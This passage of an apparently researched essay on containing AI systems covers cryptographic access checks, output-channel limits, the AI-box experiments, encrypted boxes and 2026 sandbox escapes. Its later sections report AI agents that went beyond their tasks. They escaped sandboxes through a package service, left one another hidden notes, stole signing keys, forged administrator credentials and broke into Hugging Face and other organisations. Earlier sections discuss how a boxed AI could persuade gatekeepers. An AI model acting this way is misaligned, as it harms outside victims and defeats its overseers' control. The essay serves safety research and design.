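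The NSA did not name the affected systems, so specialists tried to infer them. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency wanted operators to look for elliptic-curve schemes other than P-384 and P-521, which have larger keys, but did not list RSA. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a large quantum computer, and the announcement mentioned no progress towards one.

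Hurst was less confident about what the list meant. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. SMBlog agreed with Valsorda about the curves and took the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. He may have known more than the other commentators, or may just have wanted everyone to replace both.

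On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed part of this in a joint statement. They wrote that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there and no software update to the existing schemes will remove them. The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name a scheme, say what resources an attack would need or publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner. They had previously expected this to take several years.

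The claim that the problem is in elliptic curves comes from press reports. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), published on 8 December, summarises a *New York Times* report from the day before. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, AI models found a major vulnerability in a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography that can be exploited without a quantum computer. Reportedly, Anthropic had known since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. This agrees with Valsorda's inference about the type of scheme, but the newspaper's account doesn't establish which curves are affected or how badly.

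The US government meanwhile tried to calm people down. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the NSA and two other government offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests that this could be consistent with the urgency of the warning if an attack is barely practical, so that few organisations can afford to run it now, but will get cheaper later.

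If the reports are right, they are the most serious evidence so far against assuming that present-day cryptography will stay unbroken. Unlike HAWK, 256-bit elliptic curves protect a great many real systems, including many that verify software updates and logins. The models that found the weakness were unreleased and undergoing tests inside the companies that built them, and these are the models that a containment design most needs to hold.

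### From a weakness to an escape

A confined AI that knew of such a weakness would still have to carry out the computation. If an agent secretly used 1,000 processors for a month, each performing 10¹² steps of an attack per second, it would complete about 2⁷¹ steps. Suppose a new method reduced the number of steps needed to forge a signature from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁸⁰, a disastrous loss of strength by ordinary standards. The agent would still need nearly 40 years. If the number fell to 2⁶⁰, it would need less than half an hour. The public doesn't know the real figure, but operators can at least limit an agent's computing power and monitor how it uses it.

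Encryption may also have to resist attack for longer than an access check does. Someone can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when a better attack appears. According to SMBlog, the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. A signature that controls access only has to be hard to forge while some machine still accepts it. Once the company in the earlier example has replaced the manager's key and its computers reject the old one, a signature forged under the old key no longer grants access.

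But the replacement has to be complete. Valsorda warns that authentication is secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. If the sandbox still accepts the old kind of signature alongside the new one, perhaps to keep an old maintenance tool working, the agent can attack the old kind. He also thinks ordinary software flaws that let attackers run code remotely might still matter more than any of this.

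### Larger keys, combined schemes and hash-based signatures

Designers can prepare for weaknesses they don't know about by using larger keys. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. If an attack halves the effective key size, as the attack on HAWK roughly did, a 256-bit secret key still has 128 bits of strength, which is too much to break by guessing. A larger key gives much less protection if the computation needed for the attack grows slowly with key size, and none in practice if the attack is as complete as the one on SIKE.

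It also helps to require several different schemes at once. The sandbox could accept a new policy only if it carries both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature, so a forger would have to break both. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The failures probably aren't independent, since an AI that can break one scheme is more likely to be able to break another. CIRG therefore encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations, and wants standards bodies to approve more kinds of public-key scheme even if they are less efficient.

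*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, as the real measure of readiness. But a mechanism that can replace the algorithm behind a sandbox's cryptographic check can also weaken that check, so it needs protection at least as strong as the check itself. If only the old signature scheme protects the mechanism, an attacker who breaks that scheme can install a replacement algorithm of their choice.

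Hash-based signatures rely on much less mathematics than other public-key schemes. A hash function turns any data into a short number, and nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output. In a simple version that Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, the manager generates 256 pairs of random numbers and keeps them secret. She publishes the hash of every number as her public key. To sign a policy, she hashes it to get 256 bits. For each bit, she reveals one number from the corresponding pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the public key.

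To sign a different policy, a forger would have to either reverse the hash function to get at least one number that the manager has not revealed, or find a second policy with the same hash as the first. Apart from any weakness in the hash function, the scheme has no special structure to exploit. The manager can use each set of pairs only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers. Newer versions combine many sets under one short public key. NIST approved such a scheme, SLH-DSA, in 2024. Its signatures are about 8,000 to 50,000 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size is a nuisance for websites, which check signatures constantly, but hardly matters for a sandbox whose policy changes a few times a week.

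Hash-based signatures still have only computational security. Nobody has proved that hash functions are hard to reverse, although designers can make them messy and add rounds, as they can with symmetric ciphers.

### Authentication that no computer can break

Some access checks are secure against unlimited computing power. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published the standard method in 1981. The sender and the receiver share secret random numbers, and the sender attaches to each message a short number, called a tag, that depends on both the message and the secret. In a simple version, they agree on a prime number p and share two secret numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1. The tag t for a message m, which is also a number in that range, is the remainder after dividing by p:

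t = (a × m + b) mod p

With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the message 2 gets the tag 4, because 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. An attacker who sees the message and its tag knows that 2a + b leaves a remainder of 4. Seven pairs of secret numbers fit this, one for each possible value of a. To forge the tag for the message 3, she needs the remainder of 3a + b, which is the same as the remainder of a + 4. The seven possible values of a give seven different tags, all equally likely, so she can only guess, with a 1 in 7 chance of being right.

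The same argument works for any prime. If p is close to 2¹²⁸, the chance that a forged tag is correct is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. The argument doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve, so neither a proof that P equals NP nor a quantum computer would affect it. For messages too long to fit in one number, designers use a slightly more complicated formula, and the chance of forgery rises in proportion to the message's length but stays tiny.

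The drawback is that this method uses up shared keys. Wegman and Carter showed that the two sides can reuse a but need a new b for every message, since an attacker who saw two tags made with the same b could work out the secret. With 128-bit numbers, each message uses 16 bytes of shared key, so a million messages need 16 megabytes. Somebody has to deliver these numbers by a route that doesn't rely on breakable cryptography, such as carrying a drive from one machine to the other. The numbers also have to come from a truly random physical source, because if a program expanded them from a short secret, the security would become computational again.

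These demands make the method impractical for the internet, where billions of strangers need to check one another's messages, but they are modest for a sandbox that takes orders from one manager. A single 16-megabyte delivery would let her send a hundred authorised commands a day for more than 27 years.

The other drawback of Wegman and Carter's method is that the checking machine needs the same secret numbers as the manager. An agent that read everything on that machine would find the unused numbers and could authorise its own commands, whereas with a digital signature it would find only a public key. A designer who uses the method would therefore want to check the tags on a separate device that runs none of the agent's code.

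## Outputs and people as ways through an intact boundary

Even if nobody can forge the manager's orders, an AI agent might talk her into giving one. It might also write a useful program that she then runs on another computer, with her permissions instead of the agent's. The kernel, the processor and the cryptography could all work perfectly in both cases. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model with permitted internet access had pressured the maintainer of a real software project during a test that July. An AI whose output nobody used would avoid this risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would be useless.

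### How much an answer can carry

If a sandboxed AI system may only answer one yes-or-no question a day, it has two possible messages each day, and its operators can decide in advance what they would do after each. Another system in an equally good sandbox may be allowed to deliver a program of a million bytes, or eight million bits, which lets it choose among 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages. At one bit a day, the first system would need about 22,000 years to send as much.

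The second system is also far more useful. A program might control a factory or analyse medical scans, but a yes or no can only settle a question somebody has already thought to ask. Even a one-bit answer can do harm. If people ask an AI whether a bank will fail and publish the answer "yes", depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

The length of an answer matters less than how much freedom the AI has in choosing it. Suppose that a checking program lets through only correct answers, and that a question has N of them. The AI can also stay silent, so it has N + 1 options, and its choice carries at most

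log₂(N + 1) bits

If an AI is asked which two primes multiply to 3,233, smaller one first, there is only one correct answer and the AI controls one bit. If it is asked for a program that sorts a list, the number of correct answers is astronomically large, and some of those programs may do other things as well. An AI could also send information by choosing when to answer, so operators should release every result at a fixed time.

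Paul Christiano, a cryptography researcher who later became prominent in AI safety, proposed a way to get long answers without giving the AI this freedom. His example in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. A valid proof could still contain a hidden threat, so he suggested a filter that would tell the operators only whether the AI had supplied a valid proof. They would ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until an AI supplied one. Then they would ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0, and work out the rest bit by bit. A new AI would answer each question, and the operators would reward it for a valid proof and punish it otherwise. They would end up with the shortest proof that the AIs could find, or the first in order if there were several, so no AI would have chosen it. Christiano estimated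 that a cleverer search would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long.

The method works only if each AI supplies a proof whenever it can. Commenters objected that the AIs might all withhold the harmless proofs, leaving only one that contained their message. They could do this without communicating if each predicted that the others would reason the same way. Christiano replied that an AI that cared above all about avoiding its own punishment would have no reason to join in. But after further objections, he added a note to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all". A limit on each answer may therefore not limit a series of answers, and thirty yes-or-no answers can form more than a billion sequences.

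### The AI-box experiments

An AI that can write to a person can argue for its own release. Many people have said they would refuse, and in 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this with a game. He played an AI in a box, and the other player was a gatekeeper with the power to let it out. They exchanged text messages in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid $10 in the first round and $20 in the second.

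He wrote full rules after the second round. The AI player may lie and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the agreed time is up, but may resist in any way, including by ignoring good arguments. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily chooses it. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to get free, the AI player hasn't won. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

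Both gatekeepers in 2002 let Yudkowsky out. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* describes three more rounds, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, so three of five gatekeepers released him in all. He then stopped playing because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. But secrecy also prevents others from finding out why it worked. A gatekeeper might have decided that news of a release would make the public take AI risk more seriously, a reason that wouldn't apply to releasing a real AI. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no bribes and no special trick, and that he "just did it the hard way". He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if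 the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the results would be consistent with a true release rate from about 15% to 95%.

The gatekeepers were risking a little money or pride, whereas a real one might be risking everyone's lives and so might be harder to persuade. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came after the stakes went up, although so did one of his wins. But a real AI might have months instead of two hours, might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and could use the kinds of trickery that his rules exclude.

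A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a player's account of losing as the AI, raised what seems a better objection. The commenter would respond to a plausible argument from a real AI by thinking about it overnight and asking other people. In the game, a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is told at once that the week has passed, and may not talk to friends. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them. A real laboratory could require several people to agree, after a delay, before anyone gives an AI more access. An AI that worked on the whole group for months might still persuade them, but the published games don't test that either.

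Other people have since played. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing. So Yudkowsky isn't the only person who can win as the AI, but nobody knows how many games went unreported.

The games are fair evidence that people are poor judges of whether they could be persuaded, but not of how often a trained team would fail. They also leave out what is probably the more ordinary danger, that the gatekeeper keeps the box closed but follows the AI's advice.

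### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box*, an analysis of question-answering oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle with goals of its own could use any answer to pursue them. Even if it always told the truth, it could steer people by choosing which truths to mention.

The design assumes that the questions and answers are the oracle's only contact with the world, and that people can recognise an answer they shouldn't act on. Operators can rely less on the second assumption by writing a list of possible answers and letting the oracle pick one. With eight options, the oracle controls three bits. But someone must already have thought of the right answer, and all eight options must be safe to follow.

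Operators can also restore the oracle to the same saved state after each question, so that it can't accumulate information about the people it talks to. This helps only if later questions don't carry that information back. For example, a user who pastes an earlier answer into a new question passes a message from one copy of the oracle to another.

Another approach tries to remove the oracle's motive for manipulating anyone. Suppose an oracle predicts tomorrow's wheat price. On one day in ten, chosen at random, a machine hides the prediction from everybody, compares it with the actual price and scores the oracle. On the other days people read the prediction, but the oracle gets no score. An oracle that cares only about its score then gains nothing by influencing its readers, because nobody reads the predictions that are scored.

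This design works only for questions that a machine can check later, so it can't establish whether a new drug design is safe unless somebody tests the drug. The oracle also predicts what will happen if nobody sees its prediction, so the prediction may be wrong once people act on it. The largest assumption is that the oracle cares only about its score for that day. Containment was supposed to work whatever the AI's goals were, but this design depends on those goals.

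### Limiting what the AI knows

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed restricting an AI's knowledge as well as its outputs. An AI that has never encountered a human language or information about politics would find it hard to manipulate a person. He assumed that AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, that nobody understands how they work inside, that people insist on using them anyway, and that there is no full solution to the problem of controlling them.

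"MDL" stands for minimum description length. Developers would have a powerful AI produce the smallest program that could still learn new subjects extremely well. This program would have no room for vocabulary, history or plans about the outside world, because it doesn't need them to learn. The developers would then teach separate copies one narrow subject each, such as proving theorems, and would control and record all the material each copy studied. After every task they could restore the copy to its saved state, so it kept nothing from the work.

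The proposal relies on the fact that intelligence can't replace certain kinds of information, such as a randomly chosen key or the vocabulary of a language. Drexler points out that a system with no linguistic data can't work out a vocabulary, because it would have no basis for choosing between Chinese, English and Klingon.

Narrow specialists aren't very useful alone, so Drexler would combine them. In his example of an engineering system, one specialist discusses requirements with the users in words and sketches, and another turns these into a physical specification. Others generate and test designs but receive only the specification, so the parts with the most engineering skill never interact with a person.

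Drexler assumes that AI systems can improve themselves before they are dangerous enough to resist, or that developers can restart from an earlier, harmless version. If neither holds, the AI doing the distilling might hide a plan inside parts that the small program needs. He replies that the process could rebuild those parts in a fresh and compact form, and that developers can discard needless complexity without understanding it. But no general method can find the shortest possible version of a program, so developers couldn't be sure that their smallest version didn't contain a short hidden plan.

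He also concedes that people may find it extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from what it has been taught. For example, it could learn a good deal about human hands from designs for hand tools. Specialists that are safe separately might also be dangerous together, so he writes that these techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves. Since 2015, AI companies have mostly done the opposite of what he proposed, training general systems on vast amounts of text about people and computers. Applying his method to such a system after training would require first distilling most of that knowledge out of it.

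### Christiano's cryptographic box

An AI can bypass all these limits on outputs if it can send messages through heat, radio emissions or the timing of its work. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed blocking every such route by running the AI in encrypted form.

Homomorphic encryption lets someone do useful computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, which most ciphers don't allow. Schneier's *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* gives the example of multiplying an AES-encrypted number by 2, which produces gibberish when decrypted. The simplest form of RSA has a limited version of the homomorphic property. Suppose the public key consists of 3,233, which is the product of two primes, and 17. Anyone can then encrypt a number by raising it to the 17th power and taking the remainder after dividing by 3,233. This turns 2 into 1,752 and 3 into 1,211. Multiplying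 those and taking the remainder again gives 824, which is the encrypted form of 6. Whoever did the multiplication has computed 2 × 3 without seeing the 2, the 3, or the 6.

RSA allows only multiplication on encrypted data. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a scheme that also allows addition. The two together are enough to run any program, because all of a computer's basic operations on bits can be built from them. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, his account of the work, describes the scheme as a way to let someone process data without giving them access to it.

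In Christiano's scheme, the AI takes the place of the data:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's code, the problem and any information it needs with a public key. They keep the private key well away from the computer.
2. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time. To the AI, everything inside looks normal. To the computer, and to anyone watching it, the data look like random numbers.
3. A short checking program, which also runs in encrypted form, tests the AI's answer.
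4. The operators delete the AI and decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the answer passed.
5. If it passed, they decrypt the answer. Otherwise they decrypt nothing more.

Only a holder of the private key can read the result. In Christiano's main example, the result is a second AI that the checker has certified as friendly to people. The operators run that AI encrypted too, and decrypt only its message.

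The guarantee follows from the definition of secure encryption. Let D be any observer or device with a feasible amount of computing power. If the encryption is secure, then

|P(D reacts to the encrypted AI) − P(D reacts to an encrypted harmless program)| ≤ ε

where the two programs are the same length and run for the same time, and ε is negligibly small. If the AI could cause a detectable radio signal, somebody could tell the two programs apart by listening for it, and would thereby have broken the encryption. The argument doesn't depend on knowing which physical effects the AI might use, so it also covers the unknown ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

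One commenter suggested that the AI could still send Morse code by alternating long and short calculations. It can't, because the computer never learns what the AI is doing and so can't do anything differently as a result. When an ordinary program reaches a choice between two results, x and y, it computes only the one it needs. The encrypted version has to compute both and combine them as

s × x + (1 − s) × y

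where s is an encrypted 1 or 0. The computer performs the same steps whichever result the AI wanted.

The box requires trust in the cryptography instead of the hardware, and Gentry's original scheme relied on a kind of structured-lattice problem that has recently come under more doubt. The box also doesn't protect the machine that holds the private key. Christiano noted that decryption gives off radiation that might reveal the key to an AI with enough sensor data. He suggested ways to destroy or restrict the key but hadn't worked them out.

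### Comments on the box

Christiano himself thought the weak point was the test for friendliness, not the quarantine. Yudkowsky agreed about the test. He thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly while still being unable to build a friendly one themselves. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that the box could be used for more modest problems that have a single checkable answer and don't require a definition of friendliness. That reply seems right, but it brings back the trade-off between useful answers and safe ones.

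Several commenters looked for ways the AI could influence people without sending anything. Its keepers might worry, for example, that it had created conscious beings inside the box and would make them suffer until somebody released it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the keepers can think of the threat themselves. Another commenter expected that somebody with the key would eventually decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity.

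Others preferred a plain sandbox. One argued that people who can't correctly write a program that denies access can't be trusted to implement advanced cryptography either. Christiano answered that a plain sandbox could always fail because of a physical effect nobody has thought of, whereas a cryptographic one can fail only if his assumptions or code are wrong. Much later, someone who appears to be Christiano commented that the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

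### The cost of running an AI encrypted

Christiano guessed in 2010 that an encrypted program would run a couple of billion times slower than normal, even on special hardware. He wouldn't have been surprised if researchers eventually reduced the slowdown to a factor of 100. A commenter pointed out that the program is slow partly because the piece of memory it is using must be hidden from the computer running it, so a simple design has to process all of the memory at every step.

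*FHE can't save us*, a 2024 forum post that its author has since revised, estimates that FHE makes computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower. An hour's work would take about six weeks at the low end and 114 years at the high end. The post's own example is much slower, with nine seconds to multiply two encrypted 32-bit numbers, against nanoseconds for ordinary ones, a factor of billions. But the post also uses a formula in which the computation required doubles with every further step in a sequence, which looks like a mistake. Each operation adds some error to the encrypted data, but Gentry's method reduces that error along the way, so the computation per step needn't grow with the length of the program.

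According to the post, hardware breakthroughs might reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times, but no company under competitive pressure would voluntarily pay even ten times as much to train a model. That seems right for training, but it is less clear that companies would refuse to pay that much for a short, valuable calculation by an existing AI, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind.

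The author also worries that whoever holds the key, whether a person or a company, would decide whether anyone could use a superintelligent system. Cryptographers can split a key so that, for example, any five of eight holders must cooperate to decrypt something. This would also prevent a single holder from decrypting something out of curiosity, though five could still do so together.

A more recent comment on Christiano's post recommends secure multi-party computation, which splits the computation among several machines. Each machine holds numbers that look random on their own and reveal the data only in combination. To share a secret bit between two machines, for instance, the method gives one a random bit and the other the same bit if the secret is 0 or the opposite bit if it is 1. The commenter says that this is far faster than homomorphic encryption and doesn't depend on any problem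 being hard to solve. Used alone, it could offer unconditional security, provided that the machines exchange only what the method requires and that the people who run them never pool their shares. "FHE can't save us" estimates that adding it to homomorphic encryption would multiply the overhead by another 100 or more.

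## Sandbox failures recorded in 2026

The sandboxes AI companies used in 2026 were far simpler than an encrypted box. Most were containers or virtual machines with limits on network access. Several failed between April and July, and the companies' own accounts show which assumptions behind the strong containment claim were false in each case.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report released with it on 26 August.

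The tests measured how well the models could attack software. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most that the models could do, OpenAI turned off the filters that stop its commercial models from doing such work. It also didn't apply the system it used elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, accounted for about 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The paper summarises an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk.

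OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, but nobody had told them to leave their sandboxes. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concludes that agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

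The incident is therefore better evidence of what models are inclined to do than a test in which researchers order a model to escape, although the models involved lacked their usual safeguards. When OpenAI later gave a model the standard instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, its tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. However, a sandbox is supposed to contain a model even when it lacks them.

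### The service that crossed the boundary

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test system as a "highly isolated environment". The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. To let the agents install software packages, OpenAI gave them access to a shared service on its own network that downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies. The service came from another company and had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. The agents found some of these flaws and used them to reach the internet.

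Tracing what an agent could reach, as an analyst would in an object-capability system, gives a warning about this design:

R₀ = {agent}

R₁ = {agent, package service}

R₂ = {agent, package service, internet}

An analyst who assumed the worst about the package service would have answered "maybe" when asked whether an agent could reach the internet, even without knowing of a particular flaw. Like the helper program in the earlier example, the service became a confused deputy when it used its own network access on the agents' behalf. OpenAI's network controls did block at least one agent that tried to connect directly, but the exception made for the package service failed.

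The package service also let the agents communicate. OpenAI had given many of them the same login, which allowed them to write files to the service as well as read from it. In May, agents in separate sandboxes began leaving one another notes there, without exploiting a vulnerability. Lampson had described much the same route in 1973, with the example of a program that saves data in a file for its owner to read later.

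Between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used this kind of message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Others read the messages and refused to take part, some because they considered the attack unethical.

Communication makes a sandbox much weaker when many agents are running. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out by itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents can't communicate, only about one gets out on average. If they can, the first to succeed can tell all the others, so operators have to plan for the 70% chance that any agent succeeds, rather than the 0.1% chance that a particular one does.

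From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of its source code and took credentials for other company systems. They also used four accounts on other online services. Separately, on 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers, but they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found them. An operator who tried to predict the agents' targets based on what they stood to gain would probably have missed this one.

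### The delay before OpenAI made the connection

The technical report from OpenAI describes several earlier signs that something was wrong.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled later alerts did not know about the board or understand its significance |
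| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to the tests | On-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package service crashed, staff found that an intruder had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
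| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package service | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face recognised from its own investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible, and told the public the next day |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's models had attacked another company. Despite the repair in early July, the agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

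Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before it knew where the attack came from. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open-weight model on its own machines after usage policies had blocked its forensic work. The Record said it was unclear whether OpenAI would otherwise have identified the attack. According to OpenAI's later account, an alert on its own network started the investigation that led to the discovery, but the alert came six days after the main break-in, and OpenAI confirmed the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

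OpenAI states that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they might be less reliable against a different kind of attack. Staff did receive an alert on 27 June, but they traced it to the right tests and let them continue. Layered defences like those in the RAND report help only if the people who notice an attacker also realise how serious the situation is.

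### Stolen keys and forged credentials

On 13 July, agents took control of the package service and obtained the private key it used to sign credentials, which are digital passes that state what their holder may do. The agents used the key to make themselves administrator credentials, which the service accepted. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to do the same.

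The agents didn't break any cryptography to do this. A signature check accepts anything signed with the right private key, no matter who signed it, so a longer key or a post-quantum scheme would have made no difference.

The agents got other credentials without stealing a key. In June, a flaw in the package service caused it to issue administrator credentials to agents that weren't entitled to them. In July, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. The incident broke the assumption that keys and passwords stay secret, but it didn't test whether the mathematics is sound. An AI system that can obtain a key this way doesn't need the kind of discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

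The theft was also possible because the package service issued credentials automatically, which left its signing key, unlike the manager's in the earlier example, within reach of anyone who took over the service. A separate signing device would have protected the key, but agents in control of the service could perhaps still have used the device to sign credentials, unless the device itself restricted what could be signed.

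The forgery on 19 July worked because the service still accepted signatures made with the stolen key. Operators can't be expected to replace a key quickly if they don't know it has been stolen.

### The pause and the redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the tests from running and cut the sandboxes off from the package service, which it later removed from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the internal model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

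OpenAI paused training partly because of the incident and partly because it had found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in the company's safety policy. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Forlini adds that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

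Under the new design, high-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network restrictions. OpenAI now forbids "direct or transitive Internet access" for such code, so it may not reach the internet through another program either. This limits the code's authority, whereas the old rule mostly limited its permissions. A service may still supply cached internet content as an exception when a particular task needs it. OpenAI has added more controls around this service, but it is another opening in the boundary whose security depends on the software behind it.

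The company estimates that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff had already found that the alert was genuine.

Most of what the public knows about why the sandbox failed comes from OpenAI, which engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be believable on the main facts. METR and Redwood also investigated, without payment and with about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the planned repairs,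 so their investigation doesn't help to show whether the redesign would hold.

### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic described an earlier escape in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Researchers had put an early version of the model in a sandbox meant to let it reach only a few chosen online services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and to send a message to the researcher in charge. The model developed a way to get broad internet access and sent the message.

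Because the model was following an instruction, its escape is evidence only of ability. Its next action is better evidence of what it is inclined to do. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*, the model posted details of its method on several publicly reachable websites without being asked. Anthropic said that the model did not access its own weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

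### Open connections in outside tests

After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own cyberattack tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. All three involved test systems belonging to Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

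The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
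- An internal research model broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew at the time that the connection was open, and the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not detected the attacks. Detection was worse than in the OpenAI case, where the victim noticed the break-in. Anthropic later widened its search, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the total at four cases, all in tests built by the same partner.

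Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. An independent testing company had misconfigured a test, and a model Meta was developing got onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of the US congressman Ted Lieu.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, which led it to discover that an Anthropic model had put pressure on a software maintainer. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also being tested there. AISI had deliberately given the Anthropic model internet access, so the model didn't have to get past a network boundary.

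### How much misconfiguration explains

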